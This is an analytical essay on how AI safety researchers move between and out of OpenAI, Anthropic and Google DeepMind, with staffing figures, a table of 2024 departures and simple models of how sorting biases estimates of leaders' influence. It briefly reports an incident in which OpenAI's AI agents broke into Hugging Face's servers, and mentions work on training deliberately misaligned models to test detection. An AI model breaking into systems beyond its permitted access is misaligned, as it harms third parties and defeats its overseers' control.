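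The split explains only why Anthropic started with a high share of safety staff. The founders' beliefs may still have led them to create most of the safety posts added after 2021.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much more. To make the system trustworthy, the team would use AI to help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside models, and deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

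OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" ("compute" means computing power). It also invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. Such recruits would have added to total safety work.

However, Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). By May 2024 the new team had about 25 members, fewer than the 30 alignment researchers Hilton had counted in 2022. The two figures are based on different definitions, but they are not evidence that the announcement led to a large increase in safety posts.

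*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received close to the promised amount of compute. One of them said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have delayed most of the compute until 2027 without breaking its promise. But executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets, which is hard to reconcile with any serious plan to deliver. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

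In November 2023 the board, including Sutskever, fired Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in him. Most of the staff demanded his return, and he was back within days. Sutskever left the board and never resumed work at OpenAI. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute grew worse afterwards. Sutskever had been its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

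If the five are right, the chief scientist's belief mattered most for this team. Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk and ran the company both before and after the crisis, but Sutskever lost his influence. This is some evidence for a leader effect, but it does not isolate the effect of Sutskever's worry about AI, because executives may also have been reluctant to help the team of someone who had just tried to remove Altman.

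Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within hours of each other on 14 May 2024. That week OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more testing of models under development and less reliance on theories about future ones.

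Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had merged its safety researchers into its broader research arm. This approach has some merit, because safety researchers who sit beside the people training a model may learn of problems earlier and have more say in fixing them. OpenAI had also announced closer integration of research, product and safety when Amodei left in 2020. Once merged, the researchers would no longer appear in a count of dedicated safety teams, even if their work barely changed.

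### Who left in 2024, and what they said

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that August that the company had lost nearly half the people working on the long-term risks of AGI, with about 16 of about 30 remaining (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His estimate leaves out new hires, so the headcount may have fallen by less than 14. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

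OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems," believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. OpenAI had set up a board committee on safety and security in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to the board.

OpenAI's growth also reduced the share of its staff working on safety, as growth can at Anthropic. The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack on AI and capitalism, reports that OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. A safety staff of 30 would be 3.9% of 770 employees but 1.8% of 1,700, and a safety staff of 16 would be 0.9% of 1,700.

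The table combines Goldman's names with a dated list from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) and reports on individual leavers. A dash means these reports give no reason or no next employer.

| Person | Date of leaving | Stated reason | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resigned** | | | |
| William Saunders | February 2024 | "No comment" | — |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly | — |
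| Cullen O'Keefe (policy and law) | By May 2024 | — | Institute for Law & AI |
| Ryan Lowe | By May 2024 | — | Own projects |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | A personally meaningful project | Safe Superintelligence, which he founded |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Disagreed with leaders over priorities; too little compute | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | July 2024 | — | — |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | By August 2024 | — | — |
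| John Schulman | August 2024 | More focus on alignment and hands-on work | Anthropic, then Mira Murati's start-up |
| Miles Brundage (policy) | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | Independent policy research |
| Rosie Campbell (policy) | 2024 | Left after OpenAI disbanded her team | — |
| **Dismissed** | | | |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | April 2024 | OpenAI alleged that they had leaked confidential information | — |

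Without O'Keefe, the table lists 15 people who had left by the end of August, close to the 14 that Kokotajlo's estimate implies. The two dismissals should not count as sorting, because neither researcher chose to leave. Mowshowitz thought the alleged leak sounded technical and harmless. If OpenAI used the leak allegation as a pretext, the dismissals would be a direct example of leaders reducing safety staff.

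A blank in the column of reasons, or a polite farewell, is weak evidence that someone left on good terms. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred people from criticising the company or mentioning that the ban existed, and anyone who broke or refused to sign the agreement stood to lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and would fix it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. Others with the same complaints may have signed and kept quiet.

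### Push and pull

Someone who changes labs needs a reason to leave one employer (a push) and a reason to choose the next (a pull). If researchers left OpenAI mainly because they had stopped trusting its leaders, Anthropic's gains would reflect OpenAI's conduct more than Amodei's beliefs.

Leike clearly resigned because of problems at OpenAI. He had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world for alignment research. In a series of posts that Mowshowitz reproduces in full, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

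Two weeks after resigning, he announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission", according to *The Breaking Point* (2025). His new team would largely pursue his old research programme: helping people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided, using weaker models to train stronger ones, and automating alignment research. He said he was drawn by the chance to continue this work and didn't mention Anthropic's leaders. Their beliefs could still have been behind the offer, as with Carlsmith's job.

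John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had overseen safety work as head of alignment science, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic*. When he left, he explicitly denied that anything at OpenAI had driven him away, saying its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He said he wanted to return to technical work alongside people deeply engaged with the same topics. A departing co-founder has reasons to be polite, but his account fits the earlier suggestion that safety researchers attract one another.

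Schulman left Anthropic after about five months to join Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, as Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*. His reason is unclear. Kahn's sources had named Murati among the executives involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips, so the move is surprising if Schulman was choosing employers by how worried their leaders were about AI.

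Other leavers had little to do with Anthropic. Kokotajlo, quoted in The Decoder, cited only his concerns about OpenAI. He had joined with substantial hope that it would behave more responsibly as it approached AGI, and "gradually lost trust" that it would. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", although he had voted to fire its chief executive six months earlier. He left to start his own lab.

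Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left after six years there. In his farewell post, quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter, he accepted that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". A lab that allowed more freedom might have suited him, but he chose non-profit work.

The table gives a new employer or specific field of work for five of those who resigned, not counting Lowe, whose projects are unspecified. Two went to Anthropic, one founded a lab, and two chose policy work outside the labs. Where the others went matters a lot, because only a move to a rival changes the staffing gap between two labs by two people, one lost and one gained.

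The push to leave OpenAI also had little to do with its leaders' professed concern about AI risk. In the year after OpenAI promised the compute, Altman's public position on extinction changed much less than his staff's trust in him, which one insider described as collapsing "like dominoes falling one by one". Ranking leaders by what they say about AI risk would not have shown the loss of trust that drove people out.

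### How one departure can lead to others

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in a declining organisation can either leave ("exit") or try to improve it from inside ("voice"). Loyalty makes them try voice for longer. His main warning was that the people who care most about quality, and would argue for it most effectively, are often the first to leave, and each exit weakens the voice of those who stay.

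The board's attempt to remove Altman was the most powerful use of voice available at OpenAI, and it failed. Lawfare noted that the board's safety-focused members, rather than Altman, lost their positions. Kokotajlo had started thinking about leaving before the crisis, but said that this outcome "sealed the deal". Gizmodo found that Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe did not appear on an early copy of the staff letter demanding Altman's return. That copy had 702 of the eventual 738 signatures, so some of the five may have signed later. Brundage was among the earliest signatories but still left within a year.

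Departures can prompt others by reducing the remaining staff's influence. Sutskever's absence cost his team its best advocate for chips, and Leike, who stayed to lead the team, cited the shortage of compute among his complaints when he resigned. His colleague Carroll Wainwright then wrote that nobody had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe, which suggests that the remaining staff had lost another advocate.

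Departures can also deprive the remaining researchers of colleagues they need. When Olah left in 2020, several members of his interpretability team stayed at OpenAI, but by 2022 most of them no longer worked on interpretability. OpenAI therefore lost more safety researchers than the number who left the company.

When someone who sat in on safety decisions resigns because they have lost confidence in the company, colleagues with less information may conclude that things are worse than they had thought. Outsiders considering a job there may do the same, which would make the leavers harder to replace. According to the Obsolete Newsletter, anyone who resigns faces a dilemma, because public criticism puts pressure on OpenAI to improve but also discourages safety-minded people from joining a company they might have been able to change.

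Brundage seems to have tried to avoid that result. In his farewell message he wrote that OpenAI needed employees who cared deeply about its mission, and told colleagues they had an obligation to speak up. He was asking them to use voice after choosing exit himself, but people can do both. Hirschman pointed out that people cannot fully escape an organisation whose actions affect everyone, and a safety researcher who leaves OpenAI still has to live with whatever it builds. Four months after resigning, Kokotajlo wrote a letter with Saunders to the sponsor of a Californian AI safety bill, criticising OpenAI's opposition to the bill. OpenAI's exit agreements had made such criticism risky for anyone who wanted to keep their shares.

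An example borrowed from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on riots shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose Birch has ten safety researchers. One will leave whatever happens, another will leave once one colleague has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on. Eventually all ten leave. Now suppose the researcher who would have left after one resignation waits for two. The first researcher still leaves, but nobody follows. Birch keeps nine safety researchers instead of none, even though its leader is the same and its staff almost identical.

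### Were people "individually giving up"?

Kokotajlo told Goldman that the 2024 departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". In 2020, by contrast, Daniela Amodei negotiated the exit terms for a group that planned to work together. The 2024 departures could still have formed a chain, as at Birch, where the ten researchers never discuss their plans and each decides alone after seeing who has already left.

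The remark fits a simpler explanation at least as well. All of OpenAI's AGI safety staff lived through the same board crisis and watched the company shift towards products, so many of them could have left in the same year even if no one's departure influenced anyone else's. Suppose each of 30 people had a 7.5% chance of leaving each month, regardless of what their colleagues did. After eight months, about 16 would remain on average, which matches Kokotajlo's figure for August 2024.

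Kokotajlo also called the exodus "slow and steady", whereas a chain reaction would normally speed up as more people left. His decision doesn't look like a reaction to his colleagues' resignations, since he was thinking of leaving before the board crisis and later wished he had gone sooner. Sutskever and Leike announced their exits within hours of each other, but they ran the same team and may have had the same reasons.

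The better evidence for knock-on effects concerns influence and jobs. Five of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's position worsened after Sutskever stopped working, and OpenAI dissolved the team in the week Leike resigned. OpenAI also disbanded the AGI readiness team when Brundage left, though it is unclear whether his resignation led to the closure or the plan to close the team helped him decide to go. Campbell, who worked on that team, left afterwards, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she testified that the company had moved from research towards products.

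Some of Brundage's projects went to a new mission alignment team. OpenAI later disbanded that team too and moved its seven members elsewhere in the company, as Platformer reports in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In these cases, OpenAI's leaders either broke up the team in response to a departure or had been about to break it up anyway, so even a resignation that looks like a response to a colleague's exit may be partly the result of the leaders' decision.

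## Moves since 2025, between labs and out of them

The people who left OpenAI in 2024 were few enough to track individually. Since then, two firms that collect career data have measured moves between the labs in aggregate. Neither firm separates safety researchers from other technical staff, so their figures can't show how safety researchers sort themselves among the labs. But they do show how technical staff move in general, and safety researchers' moves are evidence of a special concern with the mission only if they differ from that general pattern.

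### The measured flows

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire also calculated the share of each lab's recruits who were still there two years later. This analysis covers 2023 and 2024, excludes xAI because it was too new, and relies on self-reported dates, some of which are wrong or missing.

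The firm's next report, SignalFire (2026), has no newer figures for either measure. It finds that the labs' staffing increasingly resembles that of big technology companies, and that 9.2% of lab employees work in recruiting and human resources.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British company. Zeki used public information from August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It excluded managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical staff, and may have missed some people who qualified.

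| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | no figure |

Google DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures can't be compared with the other labs' ratios because it covers a different period, which was unusually bad for the lab. In August 2026 the lab's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to found a start-up. In the second quarter of 2023 the lab had about 12 arrivals per departure.

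The ratio of arrivals to departures depends on growth as well as loyalty. At 22 arrivals per departure, Anthropic gains a net 21 people for each one who leaves. If its technical staff grew by 152% in a year, the people who left amounted to about 7% of the staff it started with (152 ÷ 21). The same calculation for OpenAI gives 21% (97 ÷ 4.7). By this estimate, people left OpenAI at about three times the rate they left Anthropic, although the arrival ratios differ by a factor of four. The estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone. SignalFire's retention figures imply a smaller difference, with about 11% of recruits leaving Anthropic each year and 18% leaving OpenAI.

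Anthropic's staff turnover is low for an AI lab but similar to that of engineers elsewhere. SignalFire's 2026 report puts yearly turnover among engineers at a group of big technology companies at about 9%. Hiring at those companies was 25% below its 2019 level, though, so their engineers probably had fewer jobs to move to.

People can also stay for reasons unrelated to a lab's mission. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes reports that Google DeepMind bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while keeping them on full pay. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers more than $2 million in bonuses, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to keep them from joining Sutskever's start-up. OpenAI still had lower retention than DeepMind or Anthropic.

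### How much of the flow growth can explain

A lab that grows faster than its rivals hires more people from them than it loses to them, even if nobody prefers it. Suppose two labs, Birch and Ash, have 2,000 and 500 technical staff in an industry of 100,000. Birch grows by 97% in a year and Ash by 152%, the rates Zeki gives for OpenAI and Anthropic, and both fill their new posts at random from the industry. Ash has 760 posts to fill, and 2% of the industry works at Birch, so about 15 people move from Birch to Ash. Birch has 1,940 posts to fill, and 0.5% of the industry works at Ash, so about 10 people move the other way.

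The ratio of 15 to 10 is the ratio of the labs' growth rates, about 1.6 to one, because their sizes cancel out. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio of growth rates is 5.6 to one. Labs also have openings when people leave, which would bring both ratios closer to one.

Growth could therefore explain much of the flow from Google DeepMind but very little of the eight-to-one flow from OpenAI. The periods don't match exactly, and SignalFire doesn't say whether its ratio compares numbers of moves, as this calculation does, or each engineer's chance of moving. Still, engineers seem to have preferred Anthropic to OpenAI.

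People who preferred Anthropic may not have cared what its leaders said about extinction. SignalFire says Anthropic appealed to them because it was the exciting new start-up, gave researchers autonomy, offered flexible work and clear career paths, and made a model that many developers liked using. Shares in a company that had not yet gone public were another attraction.

### Famous recruits who don't work on safety

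Some of Anthropic's best-known recruits went there to build models. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, joined the team responsible for Claude's main training runs in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June, and two colleagues from the protein project followed. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI within a day of Jumper leaving.

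Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If leaders' stated concern about AI risk had decided these moves, Meta should have come last, since its leaders never signed the statement on extinction risk. Current and former staff told Nolan that Meta and Microsoft had made cash-heavy offers, that morale at Google DeepMind was falling, and that some colleagues wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public.

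Google DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive papers. Zeki's researchers think this made the lab less attractive, which fits Stern's finding that scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. A safety researcher might leave for the same reason, and an outsider could easily mistake the move for a choice about catastrophic risk.

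### What a count of safety researchers would have to show

Suppose that over two years 80 engineers move from Birch to Ash, whose leader warns of catastrophe, and 10 move from Ash to Birch. In the same period, 8 safety researchers move to Ash and 1 moves to Birch. Both groups favor Ash by eight to one, so these moves are not evidence that safety researchers care more about the warnings than engineers do.

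A higher ratio among safety researchers than among other technical staff, for the same two labs over the same period, would be evidence of a special preference. The comparison would have to account for how many safety posts each lab was trying to fill, since a lab that had just doubled its safety budget would attract safety researchers even if they didn't care who led it.

There are so few safety researchers that chance could easily hide a difference between their moves and the engineers', or create the appearance of one. If safety researchers moved exactly as the engineers do, each move would have an eight in nine chance of being to Ash, and a set of nine moves would all be to Ash 35% of the time. The probability of every move being to Ash would fall below 5% only with 26 or more moves.

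A count would also need to record whether the posts people leave are refilled. A move from Birch to Ash widens the gap by two people if Birch leaves the post empty, but by only one if Birch fills it from outside the labs.

The comparison could also understate sorting, because some engineers care about the mission too, and subtracting their ratio from the safety researchers' ratio would remove any sorting the two groups have in common. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September 2026, had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year. He worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, so a count by job would put him among the ordinary engineers, although he worried about extinction as much as many safety researchers do.

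### Safety researchers who changed labs

The publicly known moves between OpenAI and Anthropic went in both directions in 2026. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's Model Policy safety research team, joined Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year at OpenAI, she led research on how models should respond to users who seem emotionally dependent on them or mentally unwell. Her move would widen the gap between the two labs in a broad count of safety staff, but it is unclear whether her old job would belong in a count limited to work on extinction risk.

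Dylan Scandinaro left safety work at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, a post advertised at $555,000 plus equity. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes his announcement, which mentioned "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". He was evidently worried about AI, but he still left the lab with the strongest reputation for concern about its risks. He may have expected the senior post to give him more influence.

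One move each way is weak evidence against a preference for Anthropic. If safety researchers moved at the engineers' ratio of eight to one, two moves would split evenly about 20% of the time. News outlets also report mostly on senior people, whose choices depend heavily on which top jobs are open.

OpenAI has also recruited safety researchers from outside the labs. Jasmine Wang came from the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, and Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. Hiring them increased OpenAI's safety staff without taking anyone from a rival lab, though both already worked on AI safety. A third researcher, Tomek Korbak, had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI.

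OpenAI then fired all three around the start of October 2026. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for the investigation.

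Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their own account of the events behind the firings in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They write that they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email meant for an executive, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI has not published enough detail for people outside the company to decide who is right.

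Like the 2024 dismissals, these do not count as sorting, but they could cause it if they make other safety researchers reluctant to join or stay at OpenAI. The letter warns that colleagues are now afraid to speak, but also says OpenAI's open culture was part of what had made the company special. Researchers who valued that culture had good reason to choose OpenAI over a lab whose leader worried more about AI risk.

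### Exits from OpenAI without a move to a rival

Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI in July 2026 looks more like the result of a reorganisation than of a change in his views on the mission. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. OpenAI kept the top safety post and named Saachi Jain as interim head while it looked for a permanent replacement. Nobody has reported where Heidecke went next.

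Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as OpenAI's head of safety systems, left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines. She left that company in 2026, saying that being a founder was damaging her health. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* relays a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Many safety researchers regard this as among the most dangerous kinds of AI work. If the report is right, her return did not add to OpenAI's safety headcount.

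David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn. In an essay for The Atlantic, described in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he praised his colleagues but argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to adopt layers of backup like those that keep a single mistake at a nuclear power plant from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

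Robinson's timing fits poorly with the idea that researchers follow leaders' warnings. Altman had just backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and in the week the essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. Robinson had presumably already made up his mind by then, but the cancelled launch might not have changed it anyway, because he was judging how OpenAI worked from day to day.

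The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI around the time of the 2020–21 split, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company. He may have more influence there than most safety staff, but a count of safety staff would not include him.

### Researchers who left the labs altogether

Leaders' warnings can't explain how a researcher chooses between labs if the researcher rejects every lab. Several people did so in 2026, including some at Anthropic, where the theory of sorting predicts that worried researchers should be most content.

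Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February and wrote in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril". According to ABC15, an Arizona television station, Sharma also wrote that it is hard to let an organisation's values govern what it does.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and says the problem "is not about one particular company". Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but Benton thought that was partly luck. Benton also thought governments were unlikely to restrain the companies while nobody outside could see what they were building, and so wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

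Josh Engels of Google DeepMind also moved into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

Coxon left the industry entirely, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had seen both OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs that researchers most often compare. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His remarks support the view that Anthropic attracts more worried people, or makes people more worried once they arrive. But he thought neither company was acting responsibly.

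He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also complained of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. Unlike Leike in 2024, he was objecting less to broken promises than to the reasoning that had persuaded people worried about AI risk to build powerful AI.

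### Bengio's call, and the case for staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to quit the leading AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work at these companies does too little to slow a dangerous race, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. Altman and Amodei had recently given speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to Bengio's own, but he thought their actions did not match their words. He also rejected the argument that each company has to win the race because its rivals, or China, would be less responsible.

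Bengio was recruiting as well as advising. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that won't scheme against people. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but that it lacked time and people. LawZero's need for staff gives him an interest in researchers leaving the labs. Its funding also makes his advice more practical, since few people can follow it unless someone outside the labs will pay them to do safety research.

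He conceded that there are good reasons to stay, most importantly that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. A researcher who wants to study the most capable models before release usually has to work for the company that trains them. METR's investigation at OpenAI is a partial exception, but it depended on OpenAI's consent and on insiders such as Korbak.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is as worried as many who leave. Responding to Coxon's resignation, he agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, though it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers tend to be more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less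 responsible competitors.

Benton, who once worked under Hubinger, sympathetically describes the dilemma of many safety researchers, who feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The worry about replacement is a stronger reason to stay in some jobs than in others. A lab can probably replace one of many engineers easily, but it may not find an equally stubborn successor to someone who would block an unsafe release.

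Staff who stay can also press for change together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Even after OpenAI fired them, Korbak and colleagues urged their former coworkers to keep holding the company to its mission. If everyone sympathetic to Bengio left, such letters would have far fewer signatures from people the labs need. But those who stay may get used to the risks. Bengio quotes Coxon describing an atmosphere in which people accept that the race is happening and try only to do their own part safely.

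### When the most worried prefer no lab

In sorting models, the workers who care most about a mission are the last to leave an employer that shares it. The exits of 2026 suggest that this can reverse among researchers who are very worried about AI risk, since they may think that no lab should be in the race. Moderately worried researchers may still want to help the most careful lab win.

Suppose there are ten safety researchers, one at each level of worry from 1 to 10. The five most worried work at a lab called Ash, and the other five work at Birch, whose leader is less worried than Ash's. An independent evaluator then starts hiring, and the two most worried researchers leave Ash because they prefer the evaluator to either lab. The average worry among Ash's safety staff falls from 8 to 7. Ash now has fewer safety researchers than Birch, three compared with five, although neither leader's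 beliefs have changed.

Sorting would then make the leader effect look smaller than it is, rather than larger. Ash could prevent the drop by refilling both posts. If it hired people new to safety work, the total number of safety researchers would rise from ten to twelve, counting the two at the evaluator.

A leader's warnings may also push staff out. Hearing constantly about the danger may make them more worried, and some could eventually decide that the leader's argument is a reason not to build the technology at all. A leader who never mentioned extinction would lose fewer people this way, but would also have attracted fewer of them.

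So far, such exits are probably too rare to change the labs' safety headcounts much. Only a handful of Anthropic's thousands of employees are publicly known to have left over the dangers of AI. Even if others left quietly, Anthropic was hiring fast enough to replace them many times over. The exits could have a larger effect on who leads safety work, since Sharma ran a research team. Some of the worried people now at labs may be there only because they lack a comparable job outside, so exits could increase quickly if organisations such as METR and LawZero can pay for many more posts.

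## How sorting inflates the apparent effect of leaders' beliefs

Suppose a worried leader attracts eight safety researchers from a rival lab. Whether those eight count as an effect of the leader's beliefs depends on what we want to know. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on research methods, argues that every quantitative study should precisely define the quantity it aims to measure, independently of any statistical model. People who say that worried leaders employ more safety researchers rarely do this, so they could mean several things.

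A reader may want to know how a leader's beliefs affect one lab's own headcount, such as how many safety researchers Anthropic would have if Dario Amodei were not worried about AI risk. The answer should include researchers who join because he is worried, since attracting them is one way a leader's concern affects staffing, just as setting a budget is. Sorting therefore doesn't bias the answer to this question. A board that wants a strong safety team has little reason to care whether its researchers came from a rival lab.

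The question could instead be how many posts a leader chose to fund. Sorting then biases the answer, because some of the lab's researchers would have had a safety job anyway and merely prefer this employer. Sorting also biases the answer if the question is how many safety researchers there are in total, because a researcher who changes labs adds nobody to the total unless the old lab finds a replacement. The move may still do some good that a headcount won't measure, if the researcher works better for a leader who shares their aims.

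### Two labs that start level

Suppose two labs, Ash and Birch, each have 30 safety researchers when Ash's leader becomes worried about AI. Ash creates ten new posts and fills them with people who have never done safety research. Eight of Birch's researchers also move to Ash, which would have been willing to hire them under any leader. Birch may then replace some or all of the eight with people from outside the field.

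Let c be the number of new posts that Ash fills from outside, m the number of researchers who move, and r the fraction of its losses that Birch refills from outside. Ash gains c + m people. Birch loses m and gets rm back, so it ends up m(1 − r) below where it started. The gap between the labs is the sum of Ash's gain and Birch's net loss:

c + m + m(1 − r) = c + m(2 − r)

The moves between the labs cancel out in the total, so the field gains only the outsiders, c + rm.

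| Share of losses that Birch refills | Ash's safety staff | Birch's safety staff | Gap | Gain to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 22 | 26 | 10 |
| Half | 48 | 26 | 22 | 14 |
| All | 48 | 30 | 18 | 18 |

If Birch refills none of the posts, the gap is 26, although only ten more people are doing safety research. The difference between the gap and the field's gain is always 2m(1 − r), twice the number of posts Birch leaves empty. The difference is zero when Birch refills every post, even though eight people have changed employers because of a leader's beliefs.

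The gap between the labs can also exaggerate the effect on Ash itself. Ash gained 18 people in every row, but using Birch to estimate Ash's headcount under an indifferent leader gives a gain of 26 in the first row, because Birch lost 8. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) gives the general rule that the true effect on the group exposed to a change is the gap between it and the comparison group, plus the change's effect on the comparison group. Here that is 26 plus −8, or 18. Sorting is a legitimate part of the effect on Ash's headcount, but comparing Ash with the lab that lost the researchers counts each of them twice, once as a gain for Ash and once as a loss for Birch.

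A gap of 26 on its own shows very little about the total. Ash might have created 26 new posts and filled them without hiring anyone from Birch, so the field gained 26 people. Or 13 researchers might have moved from Birch to Ash without Birch replacing them, so the field gained nobody.

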